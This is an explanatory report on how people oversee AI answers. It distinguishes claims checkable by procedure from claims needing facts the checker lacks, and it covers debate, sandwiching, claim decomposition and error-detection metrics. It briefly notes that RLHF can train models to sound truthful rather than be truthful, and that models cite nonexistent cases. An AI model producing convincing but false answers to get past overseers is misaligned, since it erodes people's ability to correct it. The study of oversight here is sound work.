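# Human oversight of AI: claims that can be checked by procedure and claims that need knowledge the checker lacks

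## How people check AI answers and what limits them

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person reviews the system's output and decides whether to accept it. This overseer might be a contractor scoring chatbot replies or a programmer approving AI-written code. Oversight works only if the overseer notices when an output is wrong, and this becomes less certain as AI systems produce fluent answers on subjects the overseer has never studied. Some AI safety researchers now study how people can supervise systems that know more, or reason better, than they do.

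### Where human checking enters

Developers rely on human judgement when they train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters score or rank a model's outputs, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those scores. The developer then trains the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Only the raters check whether the outputs are true. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

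After a model is released, its users have to check its output. Someone who asks a question has to decide whether to act on the answer, and someone who gives a task to an agent (a model that carries out many steps by itself, such as writing and running code) has to decide whether the finished work is good enough. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, describe this as a shift in the human role from doing the work to overseeing it. Some of the users they interviewed checked less after repeated successes because further checking seemed to bring little benefit, and programmers in their controlled study often accepted work with hidden defects with high confidence.

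People also judge debates between AIs, so far mostly in experiments. The judge reads two systems arguing for opposing answers and picks one.

An overseer in any of these roles can approve a wrong output (a false acceptance) or reject or flag a right one (a false alarm). When the model is usually right, an overseer's overall accuracy hides the difference between these errors. If a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, an overseer who approves everything unread has an accuracy of 90% but catches none of the 100 errors. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with the same percentage. A careful overseer who catches half the errors and wrongly rejects a tenth of the right answers correctly judges 810 right answers and 50 wrong ones. That is an accuracy of 86%, lower than that of the overseer who read nothing, even though the careful overseer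 caught 50 more errors.

A false alarm usually leads to a second look at an answer that was fine. A false acceptance lets the error into a patient's file or the reward signal, and the approval discourages anyone from looking again. False acceptance is therefore usually the more harmful mistake, but avoiding it means rejecting more correct answers. The careful reader above rejected 90 correct answers to catch 50 errors. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out this trade-off formally, with each additional check guarding against false claims but also giving a true claim another chance to fail.

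### The assumption about difficulty

Most researchers who write about oversight expect people to fail at it once tasks become hard enough. Michael and colleagues start from the premise that an AI's truthfulness gets harder to judge as the questions get harder. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (LLMs are large language models), write that human feedback will have to stay accurate even as AIs pass expert level on important tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers better-trained judges and better review interfaces, and predicts that they will fall short because human judgement is fundamentally limited. This work assumes that people can supervise tasks up to some level of difficulty, and that models keep moving on to harder ones.

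AI answers can be too difficult to check for different reasons. Few people can check a research proof in algebraic geometry, and nobody checks a million lines of code by reading them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes two such obstacles: an agent may act faster than a person can review its work, or it may operate outside the reviewer's expertise. Extra time addresses the first obstacle but may not help a reviewer who lacks the expertise.

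Suppose an AI states that 4,837 × 2,956 = 14,298,172. Few people can confirm this at a glance, but anyone who knows school arithmetic can check it with a pencil in a few minutes by adding up the four partial products and comparing the total with the AI's answer. The same check would reveal the error if the AI had answered 14,288,172.

Now suppose the AI states that masons finished the bell tower of a certain village church in 1683. The claim is easy to understand, but it cannot be confirmed by reasoning. However clever or careful they are, an overseer who does not know the date and has no record to consult would find 1638 just as plausible. The multiplication is a harder question by any ordinary measure, but the overseer can check the answer.

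If the overseer gets hold of the parish records, the date becomes easy to check too. The overseer lacked a fact, or a way to reach it. The hypothesis is that this kind of lack predicts false acceptance better than difficulty does. This report uses "procedurally checkable claim" for cases like the multiplication and "recall-dependent claim" for cases like the date. Both terms are used for convenience and are not established in the research literature.

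Both examples are unusually pure, and even then a procedure can be hard to carry out correctly. Checking the product of two 400-digit numbers calls for the same procedure, but nearly everyone would run out of patience. Zhang and colleagues note that checks that need very little computation may still be difficult for people, who get tired, lose track and make mistakes.

### Scalable oversight and the sandwiching design

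Research on scalable oversight tries to overcome these limits. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably, through labels, reward signals or critiques, in a way that stays effective after the models reach broadly human-level performance. Many of the proposals use AI to help the overseer.

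In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge. Each gains by exposing the other's false statements, so a debater is worse off if it makes a claim its opponent can convincingly refute. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

In consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced as a baseline for debate, one AI argues for an answer with no opponent, and the judge may question it before deciding. The experimenters assign the AI the wrong answer half the time. This makes consultancy a deliberate worst case of RLHF, in which a person has only one expert to listen to and cannot trust that expert. Zhang and colleagues observe that everyday use has the same structure, since a user normally reviews one model's answer with nobody arguing the other side. However, a deployed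 model may well be right much more than half the time.

An oversight method can be scored only if someone can tell whether the overseer accepted a wrong answer. Sandwiching, a design that Bowman and colleagues take from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, makes this possible by using tasks on which a model is more capable than ordinary people and less capable than specialists. Non-experts work with the model and try to reach answers they can justifiably trust, without consulting specialists or anything specialists have written. Specialists evaluate how well the non-experts did only at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no clinical training try to get a model to give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. Experimenters can also score people against a question set with known answers instead of using specialists, as Bowman and colleagues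 did.

The non-experts in a sandwiching study are people "missing some crucial skills or knowledge", which can describe people in quite different situations. Bowman and colleagues used two tasks. One consisted of exam questions, a significant fraction of which draw on specialised knowledge, and participants lacked the facts to answer many of them. The other asked about stories of roughly 5,000 words, under a five-minute limit. Here participants lacked time, and with half an hour they could have read the story and found the answers themselves. Both tasks count as sandwiching, but a method that helps people search a story quickly may not help them when they don't know a fact they need. The researchers also excluded one participant from each group of five for scoring too well unaided, so who counted as a non-expert depended on the person as well as the questions.

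Sandwiching experiments ban written sources, but overseers today can usually consult a reference book, so the experiments may understate what overseers can check. The ban still makes sense for simulating a future in which no human expert has the answer.

### The closest published ideas

Fok and Weld (2023) come closest to this report's distinction in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an AI's explanation of its recommendation helps a person decide better only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. For a single decision, they think it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes the model's internal reasoning.

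One example is a maze that an AI says has a valid path to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can trust the AI blindly, ignore it, or solve the maze from scratch. If the AI draws the path, the person can check the answer by tracing the line. Checking is harder when an AI labels a film review positive and highlights the phrases that most influenced the label. Those phrases may be enthusiastic even if the review as a whole is damning, so inspecting them doesn't show whether the label is correct. Highlighting does work for a simple factual question, such as where Einstein was born, if the highlighted sentence comes from a source the person already trusts.

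Fok and Weld place verification on a spectrum. The person needs enough knowledge of the task to recognise a solution, such as what counts as a valid path in the maze. Verification can also work in only one direction. If a drawn path crosses a wall, the person can reject the explanation but cannot conclude that no path exists. A small change to the question can also make an explanation less useful for verification. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld conjecture that a path to the recommended exit will not help much, because the person still has to work out the paths to the other two.

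In support, Fok and Weld tabulate 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. Five involved explanations that, by their classification, allowed verification, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Three of the other 24 also showed such a gain, which Fok and Weld say may have come from seeing the AI's recommendation and confidence. The pattern is striking, but they classified the studies after the results were published, so hindsight could have influenced their judgement of which explanations allowed verification. The table also gives a reason not to sort claims by subject, since the tasks people could verify include quiz trivia and questions answerable from Wikipedia, while those they could not include a logical reasoning task.

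Their theory allows for the possibility that claims differ only in how much effort they take to check. The multiplication would take a few minutes, the bell tower would take a trip to an archive, and there would be no other difference between them. The hypothesis about procedure and recall adds that what the overseer lacks matters separately from the effort of checking, and evidence could show that to be wrong.

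Kenton and colleagues draw a related distinction in debate research. In some tasks, the debaters can read an article that the judge cannot see (information asymmetry). In others, everyone has the same material, but the judge is a weaker model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies the second kind, in which the judge has to verify or falsify a visible answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats Kenton and colleagues' argument that experiments should include gaps in reasoning and factual knowledge as well as hidden documents. Tasks without a hidden article can require either procedure or recall, since they include school mathematics, which a judge can rework, and college-level exam questions that depend on facts the judge may never have learned.

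### Goldman's novice and two experts

Philosophers discussed this problem long before language models existed. In *Charmides*, Plato asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asks a modern version of the question: when two people who both claim expertise contradict each other, can a novice be justified in believing one over the other? The novice has no opinions in the field, or none worth relying on, and cannot become an expert before having to decide. A juror listening to rival scientific witnesses is in this position.

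Goldman begins with what novices can assess directly. He calls a statement exoteric if novices may be able to find out whether it is true, and esoteric if it belongs to the specialism and they cannot find out. Novices cannot assess some esoteric statements because they do not understand the vocabulary. They understand others, such as the one dating the bell tower, but still cannot assess them.

Whether a claim is esoteric always depends on the position of the person checking it. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. It is esoteric for an ordinary person in the year 2000, but not for one standing in a Santa Fe street on that day.

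A novice has direct justification for a conclusion when they are justified in believing the premises and in believing that the premises strongly support it. The multiplication gives them this justification. Expert arguments mostly do not, because many of their premises are esoteric and the novice is badly placed to judge how far the evidence supports the conclusion. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, describes a choice between assessing the issue oneself and assessing the reliability of the people testifying, and calls self-assessment extremely unpromising. That seems right for a whole dispute between specialists, but less clearly right for each statement within it, because an argument that is mostly closed to a novice may still contain a sum they can redo. If the sum is wrong, it no longer supports the conclusion.

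Where direct assessment fails, the novice has to look for signs of who is the better expert. Goldman considers five sources of evidence:

- how the two experts argue against each other
- how many other experts agree with each side
- what third parties think of them, including their formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their past record of being right

Experts' arguments can help even a novice who cannot follow them. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never answers, the best explanation may be that the first knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification and is wary of it, because quick, smooth replies may reflect mastery but coaching also produces them. The problem is worse for a judge in an AI debate, since language models can write smoothly whether they are right or wrong. In a consultancy, the judge has no rival performance to compare.

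Counting heads is also less useful than it looks, and Goldman shows why with a short piece of probability. Let H be the disputed claim and let X be an expert who believes it. The weight of X's belief as evidence is the ratio

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).

A second believer, Y, multiplies this by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

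If Y always follows X, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1 and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if it follows X only 80% of the time, provided that the rate is the same whether H is true or false. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y had some chance of catching X's mistake. The same applies when an overseer asks a second AI model to confirm the first model's answer, so the confirmation is weak evidence if the two models share their errors.

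An expert's interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. But sometimes both experts have something to gain, and a bias shared by a whole field is very hard for an outsider to see.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence about an expert. A novice can score some of an expert's past answers because a claim that is esoteric, or beyond the novice's ability to check, when the expert makes it can become exoteric later. The novice can see whether a predicted eclipse occurs, or whether an air conditioner works again after the repair the expert recommended. If an expert is repeatedly right about such claims, the novice can recognise the expert's skill without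 sharing it. Goldman admits that novices often cannot get the record; a juror, for example, has no chance to compile one.

Track records are often easier to get for AI systems, because developers and outside researchers test models on thousands of questions with known answers. A good record supports trust in the source. If a system has been right 90% of the time, an overseer has good reason to expect its next answer to be right, but the record doesn't help them find the one in ten that is wrong. Fok and Weld note that if a person defers to an AI purely because of its past performance, the two together can never do better than the AI alone.

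## How to tell which claims a given overseer can check

To find out which of an AI's answers is wrong, the overseer has to test what each one claims.

A claim is procedurally checkable for an overseer if they can test it with the knowledge, tools and time they have. It is recall-dependent for them if testing it requires a fact they don't know and can't find with those tools in that time.

Suppose a small law office uses an AI to track deadlines. The AI writes that the other side served a judgment on 3 March, that the client has 30 days to appeal and so must appeal by 2 April, that a named case confirms this, and that no exception applies. The overseer is an administrator with no legal training who has the case file, a calendar and twenty minutes.

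An overseer checking an appeal deadline can count the days on a calendar, but she has no way to find out whether the limit is 30 days, so that claim is recall-dependent for her. If her office buys access to a legal database that she knows how to search, the claim becomes procedurally checkable because she can look up the limit. If the subscription lapses, the claim is recall-dependent again, although its wording has not changed. A lawyer who files appeals every week could check the claim without the database.

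A lookup, which means testing a claim against a source outside the AI's answer, therefore counts as a step like any other, provided that this overseer can do it. (How well people do lookups is a separate matter.)

Some claims belong to neither kind. If the AI said that none of the client's 90,000 emails mentions the judgment, the administrator would know how to test this and would have all the knowledge she needed, but she could not read all the emails in twenty minutes. Other claims, such as "the appeal is worth bringing", could not be settled by any fact.

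### Kind and difficulty

Difficulty is a different property, defined here as how much reasoning a question takes for someone who already has all the relevant facts. The table gives an example of each combination for the administrator without a database. The conference timetable example is adapted from Zhang and colleagues, who note that comparing two entries in a schedule is easy even when the whole schedule is too much to take in at once.

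| | Little reasoning, given the facts | Much reasoning, given the facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Procedurally checkable** | Thirty days after 3 March is 2 April. | This timetable of 200 talks never puts a speaker in two rooms at once. |
| **Recall-dependent** | The time limit for this kind of appeal is 30 days. | No exception changes the time limit in this case. |

False acceptances, where people accept wrong answers, should be more common in the right-hand column if difficulty causes them, and in the bottom row if missing facts do. Only the timetable and the time limit can distinguish these two explanations, because the timetable is hard but checkable and the time limit is easy but depends on recall. An experiment comparing simple sums with specialist medical questions could not do this, because both explanations predict more false acceptances in the bottom right cell than in the top left.

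### Sorting the claims in an answer

An AI's answer usually mixes the two kinds, so the overseer should begin by splitting it into single claims. The method became common in research on chatbots' factual errors. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three commercial systems of the time for biographies of 183 people. Annotators broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, starting from a draft split by a language model. Other annotators then labelled each fact as irrelevant, supported by the English Wikipedia, or not supported. The system's score for an answer is

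number of supported facts / number of facts in the answer,

averaged over all the answers it gave.

Splitting sentences into separate facts mattered because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single verdict on any of those sentences would have been partly wrong. ChatGPT's overall score was 58%, but it fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. Those systems are long out of date, but if the same pattern holds for newer ones, they will make errors most often on the subjects an overseer is least likely to know.

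An overseer should split an answer into separate claims in the same way but not use the score, because the formula gives every claim equal weight. An answer with six true claims and one false one scores 86%, even if the false claim is that no exception applies and the client loses the right to appeal by relying on it.

Splitting can also introduce mistakes. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims that a language model had split from 15 answers. Only one misstated the original, but 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. The AI's statement that the named case "confirms this" would also make no sense alone, because the reader could not tell what "this" is. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes a subtler fault, in which the split claims are true but misrepresent the original. For example, it may be true that the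 named case concerns a late appeal, but the AI claimed that the case confirms the 30-day limit.

Researchers disagree about whether splitting a claim into parts makes fact-checking more accurate. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) notes the conflicting results and proposes that splitting helps only when there is evidence for each part and the verdicts on the parts are reliable. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) adds that a poor split can make the later verdicts worse. Much of this work concerns automated checkers, whereas an overseer sorting claims only needs the split to separate the parts they can test from the rest.

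The next step is to ask, for each claim, what observation would show it to be false, and then whether this particular person can make that observation. For the appeal deadline, the answers look like this:

| Claim | What would show it false | Can the administrator observe this? |
|---|---|---|
| Service took place on 3 March. | Another date on the proof of service | Yes, in the file |
| The limit for this kind of appeal is 30 days. | A court rule with a different limit | Only with a database |
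| The count starts on the day after service. | A court rule that starts it on another day | Only with a database |
| If 4 March is day 1, day 30 is 2 April. | Another date on the calendar | Yes |
| The named case exists. | Its absence from a complete collection of cases | Only with a database |
| The case confirms the 30-day limit. | A judgment that decides something else | Only with a database, and if she can follow the judgment |
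| No exception applies. | An exception that fits the facts in the file | No, because she does not know what exceptions there might be |

The AI never stated the third claim, which is an assumption behind the date. The assumption became apparent only because the count needs a starting point.

The overseer should ask what would show that a claim is false, because apparent confirmation is easy to get. If the administrator asks the AI whether it is sure that no exception applies, the AI will probably say yes. Zhang and colleagues count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing an error however the AI responds. Clarifying questions can guide later checks but do not count as evidence.

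An overseer also can't rely on a citation that nobody has opened. Perplexity AI, one of the systems that Min and colleagues tested, searched the web and cited its sources. It gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so the presence of a citation did not indicate accuracy. The administrator has to find the named case and read it, especially as language models sometimes cite cases that do not exist.

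Sometimes the evidence against a claim is that sources don't mention it, and that evidence is only as good as the search. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims from Perplexity AI that annotators had marked as unsupported. In seven cases, no single sentence contradicted the claim, and the annotators had inferred the error from what Wikipedia left out. One of these claims was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra*, but neither her page nor the film's mentioned the other. Annotators had mislabeled another three of the 30, typically because the information was missing from the person's own page. In one of those cases, the information about Zamfir Arbore's work for the newspaper *Românul* was on the newspaper's page instead.

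Finally, the overseer marks the claims she couldn't check and notes what she would need to check them. Without a database, the administrator has tested two of the seven claims. She should mark the other five as unchecked and write down what each one needs, such as the court rule or the text of the case. Otherwise, anyone who sees her approval will assume that she checked everything. A database would let her test four of the five, if she can follow the judgment. The database might well contain every exception too, but she would have to know what to search for and when she had found them all.

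Some of the remaining claims have no written source. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people never write down most of what they know, because recording it seems to take more effort than it is worth. For example, researchers don't publish their failed experiments, and doctors don't record the possibilities they ruled out. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that only 5–20% of an organisation's knowledge is in documents, though this can hardly be more than a rough guess. In their example, a senior engineer can check an AI's factual claims about software against the documentation, but has nothing to check its judgement against when it decides whether readable code matters more than fast code. If the AI told the administrator that the clerks at this court usually overlook a missing form, she might have to find someone who had dealt with them.

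### A question of history that became a computation

Some claims about history can be tested by computation, so an overseer can't reliably sort claims by subject. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic used the company's AI model Claude to answer a question about undocumented history, and an outsider then tested the answer by computation. Treating mathematics as checkable and history as a matter of recall would save time and would classify the bell tower and the multiplication correctly, but it would misclassify that answer.

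The question concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, which computers use to sign messages and set up secure connections. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of recommended curves. Each curve depends on a "seed", a 20-byte number that a scrambling function called a hash turns into part of the curve's equation. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. Some people suspected the agency had tried many seeds until it found ones that gave curves it could break.

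The best evidence for how the seeds were made was the memory of Jerry Solinas of the NSA. According to Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, Solinas told the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein by email that the seeds were hashes of a humorous English message, but he could no longer remember the wording. Solinas died in early 2023. Later that year the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 for the original message. Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* contained only a rumour about how Solinas had made the seeds. Checking the claim then seemed to depend entirely on what someone could remember.

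The seeds that NIST published for its elliptic curves came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026) tested this by writing his own version of the program, which he describes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. It starts the generator from a given clock time, collects the output one byte at a time, and treats each block of 20 bytes as a candidate seed. It discards candidates that do not produce a valid curve. Valsorda compared the remaining candidates with the published seeds.

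When he started the generator from 01:12:04 UTC on 8 August 1997, the 1,136th candidate was the published seed for the curve P-521. The seed for P-384 was the 2,688th candidate from a clock time on 30 August. The seeds for the other three curves in this group also appeared, all from clock times between May 1997 and April 1998.

Coincidence cannot explain this. Each of these seeds appeared within the first 7,026 candidates, and 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. Trying that many candidates from every second would produce less than half a trillion numbers. There are about 10^48 possible 20-byte seeds, so the chance of hitting a particular published seed by accident is below one in 10^36.

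Readers who can program can therefore test the claim without trusting Claude, Anthropic or anyone's memory. Other readers have to rely on Valsorda, so for them the claim may still be recall-dependent. The detail in the answer also made it easier to check. Once Valsorda had the name of the generator and the clock times, he only had to run a short program. If Anthropic had announced only that the seeds came from a random number generator, he would have had to repeat the search, which Cook says took a lot of brute force.

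An overseer who checked Claude's answer against Solinas's emails, the best historical source available, would have wrongly rejected it.

Valsorda's program produces roughly twice as many acceptable seeds as NIST published, and he found no good explanation for the missing half. He suggests that a bug may have rejected valid seeds, but the computation cannot confirm this. It does remove much of the worry about a hidden weakness. Someone free to choose any clock time in those two years, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates from each, would have had about a billion options (30 bits of freedom). The technique critics had described needed 70 bits, so Valsorda concludes that the NSA cannot have used it.

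Some mathematical claims need knowledge the checker may lack. If a proof relies on a theorem from a book the reader cannot get, the reader may be able to follow every other line and still not know whether the proof works.

### Omissions, value judgements and unknown rules

Splitting an answer into claims cannot reveal what the answer leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Their score does not penalise this gap, and a system can even raise its score by writing less.

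An overseer can deal with omissions by adding to the list the claim that the answer leaves out nothing that would change the decision. The administrator can check this claim against the court's checklist for appeals, if the court publishes one. If she has no such list, the claim is recall-dependent. The AI in the example stated that no exception applies. If it had left that sentence out, the client would have faced the same danger, but the administrator would have had one fewer unchecked claim on her list.

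Value judgements need different treatment. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they consist mostly of verifiable statements, and warn that their method does not suit debatable ones. Even so, five of the 30 unsupported facts they examined were subjective, including praise for an actor that Perplexity AI had copied from a journalist.

Suppose the AI adds that the appeal is worth bringing. This claim is partly factual, since it depends on what the appeal will cost and, less certainly, on how likely it is to succeed. But how much risk the client should accept for that chance is not a factual question. No observation would show the AI's answer to be wrong, and a lawyer who disagreed with it would not have caught an error, so the client has to decide. The administrator should keep this judgment separate from the recall-dependent claims, because a specialist's approval of it would look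 like verification but would only be a second opinion.

The claims most likely to mislead an overseer depend on a rule that she could easily apply but does not know. The 30 days end on 1 April if the day of service counts as day 1, and on 2 April if the next day does. The administrator could count either way, but if she does not know that the starting day can vary, she will count in the way that seems natural, get 2 April and mark the date as checked. A rule that moves deadlines when they fall on a weekend could cause the same kind of mistake.

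By the definitions above, the deadline is recall-dependent for the administrator until she learns the counting rule, even though she believes she has tested the deadline. The sorting procedure can therefore fail because of the ignorance it is supposed to reveal. A lawyer could prevent this error by writing the rule on the office's checklist, and the administrator could then check every later deadline of the same kind herself.

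### Does anything vary except the cost of checking?

One could object that a lookup is a procedure too. The administrator could test every claim in the answer if the office bought a database or paid a lawyer for an hour, and in principle she could study law herself. On this view, which Fok and Weld's theory leaves open, claims differ only in how much time and money they take to check, and oversight is a quantitative problem. People could understand almost any single action by an AI if they investigated it for long enough, but they have to review a great many actions, and the time and money they have for each determine which errors they miss. Zhang and colleagues' model is somewhat similar in that the chance that a person carries out a check correctly depends on their effort and expertise and on the mental load of the check.

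There is good experimental evidence that the effort of checking matters. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%. The researchers measured the rate of false acceptance, which is how often participants accepted the AI's wrong suggestions.

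When the AI gave no explanation, people accepted more of its wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. In other conditions, the AI also highlighted its path through the maze, and the path crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. Highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, which took the most work to solve alone. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but were more tedious to follow, and people accepted more wrong suggestions with them than with the highlighted path.

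People accepted the fewest wrong suggestions when the error was obvious. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for a correct answer was 50 cents instead of one cent.

These results count against a strong form of the hypothesis. Every maze could be checked by procedure, but false acceptance still varied with the difficulty of the task and the effort of checking. An overseer who is able to catch an error may still not make the effort to check for it.

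The studies cannot show whether a missing fact has an effect of its own. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes partly because they require no specialised knowledge, and every wrong path crossed a wall that anyone could see. No participant was in the position of the administrator, who cannot see the mistake however long she studies the answer. A larger bonus works when people can find mistakes by trying harder. It would probably do little for someone who had to recognise a legal exception they had never heard of and could not look up.

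The objection is still largely right about large budgets. An office that could spend a month checking one deadline would find few recall-dependent claims in the answer, except those about facts that nobody recorded. Liu and colleagues also consider how much effort verification takes, and they propose reducing it by writing down unrecorded knowledge so that people can inspect and endorse it. This works only while someone still has the knowledge. By 2023 no reward could have obtained a better account from Solinas, and researchers recovered the origin of the seeds only because his method happened to leave a pattern that a computer could reproduce.

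Even if any claim can be checked with enough time and effort, the overseer has to know where to look. The administrator won't find the time limit for an appeal by spending another hour on the case file, but she might find it in a database in a minute. The time a check will take is also easier to estimate for some claims than for others. She knows roughly how long it takes to count 30 days, but not how long it would take to rule out every exception, because a search that finds nothing looks the same whether there are no exceptions or she used the wrong search terms.

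An experiment could test whether the distinction between procedurally checkable and recall-dependent claims helps predict which errors overseers catch, beyond what the time and effort of each check already predict. If it does, overseers who get more time or a larger bonus, but no new source, should catch more errors in procedurally checkable claims and hardly any more in recall-dependent ones, though they might catch a few of those by noticing inconsistencies. Giving them a source they can use should help with the recall-dependent claims. If extra time alone helped equally with both kinds, people who design reviews could drop the distinction and plan by the estimated time and effort of each check.

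## How to measure whether raters catch errors, and what the studies found

An experiment that tests whether overseers catch more errors under one condition than another needs a score that rises when they catch more. Accuracy is a poor choice because a rater who accepts everything is exactly as accurate as the model (90% in the earlier example), and the problem grows as models improve. If a model is right 98% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer without reading it is 98% accurate, while one who catches every error but also rejects 3% of the right answers is only about 97% accurate.

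The simplest remedy is to average the share of wrong answers the rater rejects and the share of right answers the rater accepts. A rater who accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin gets 0.5. The careful overseer from the earlier example, who caught half the errors and accepted nine-tenths of the right answers, gets 0.7 despite being less accurate than the overseer who read nothing.

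The first rate is of little use unless the test includes many answers known to be wrong. If a rater catches half of 100 known errors, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. With four known errors, one lucky catch raises the rate by 25 points.

### The balanced score

Zhu and colleagues measure a more specific property, error verifiability, which is whether a model's justification (the reasoning or explanation it shows with an answer) helps a reader tell if the answer is right. Some answers are so obviously right or wrong that a reader can judge them without a justification, so the researchers collect two verdicts on each answer. The baseline verdict comes from a rater who sees only the question and the answer, and the second from a rater who also reads the justification. The researchers sort the answers into four cells by baseline verdict and by whether the answer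 is actually right.

| Cell | The answer is | Baseline verdict | A good justification would |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive (FP) | wrong | accept | expose the error |
| True negative (TN) | wrong | reject | leave the rater's doubt in place |
| False negative (FN) | right | reject | show that the answer is right |
| True positive (TP) | right | accept | raise no false doubt |

For each cell, v is the fraction of answers that raters judge correctly once they have the justification. The balanced score is the plain average:

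v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4.

A rater who accepts everything at the second stage gets 0 in both cells of wrong answers and 1 in both cells of right answers, so the score is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5, however often the model is right. A perfect score is 1. The baseline verdicts must come from a more discriminating rater, because someone who accepted everything at that stage too would leave two cells empty. If a rater does equally well whatever the baseline verdict was, v_bal equals the average of the two simple rates.

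The equal weights also remove much of the effect of difficulty, because the answers that raters misjudge at first always make up half the score, however many the benchmark contains. Because v_bal treats a missed error and a false alarm alike, anyone using it to assess a review should also look at the two cells of wrong answers separately.

### Language models as raters, and nineteen students

The researchers drew 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. GSM8K contains school arithmetic word problems, and MATH500 contains competition math problems. MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro contain academic exam questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that models tend to answer confidently but incorrectly.

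Collecting human judgements on this scale was not feasible, so three small commercial models acted as raters: GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. They could reason briefly in writing before giving the baseline verdict, but had to answer yes or no immediately when they had the justification.

Zhu and colleagues chose this arrangement after comparing the models with people. They recruited 19 university students who had passed a screening test in mathematics and English, and showed them answers to 40 MATH500 problems. Ten problems came from each cell, so half the answers were wrong and accepting all of them would have scored 50%. Each student judged eight problems from the answer alone and eight others with the full justification. Students could not use scratch paper or calculators, had four minutes per problem, and were paid more for higher accuracy.

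The students were right 83.6% of the time without the justification and 80.9% with it. The difference is about four judgements out of roughly 150 in each condition, so it is weak evidence that justifications do harm and better evidence that they add little for people who can work out the problem themselves. The models' results are consistent with this. When they had to give a verdict immediately, they were right 55.0% of the time from the answer alone and 84.8% with the justification.

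Agreement between the models and the students was measured with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.07 when the models judged bare answers instantly, 0.48 when they could reason first, and 0.50 when they judged instantly but saw the justification. The last two figures indicate moderate agreement. They cover only mathematics, since no person in the study judged a factual question.

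### Mathematics compared with factual questions

The table averages results from three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B), which provide the most useful comparison for the hypothesis about procedure and recall. The last two columns show how often raters corrected a wrong first verdict after reading the justification.

| Benchmark | Models' accuracy | v_bal | Wrong answers first accepted, then rejected | Right answers first rejected, then accepted |
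|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (easy mathematics) | 80.5% | 0.76 | 50% | 80% |
| MATH500 (hard mathematics) | 42.7% | 0.76 | 66% | 67% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.5% | 0.64 | 39% | 49% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 45.4% | 0.66 | 39% | 55% |

Difficulty does not explain this pattern well. Measured by the models' accuracy, MMLU is harder than GSM8K and easier than MATH500. If difficulty explained the scores, MMLU's would fall between the other two, but it is well below both. TruthfulQA and MATH500 are about equally hard for the models, yet their scores differ by 0.09. MMLU-Pro scored slightly higher than MMLU in a separate comparison, even though the models answered only 36% of its questions correctly.

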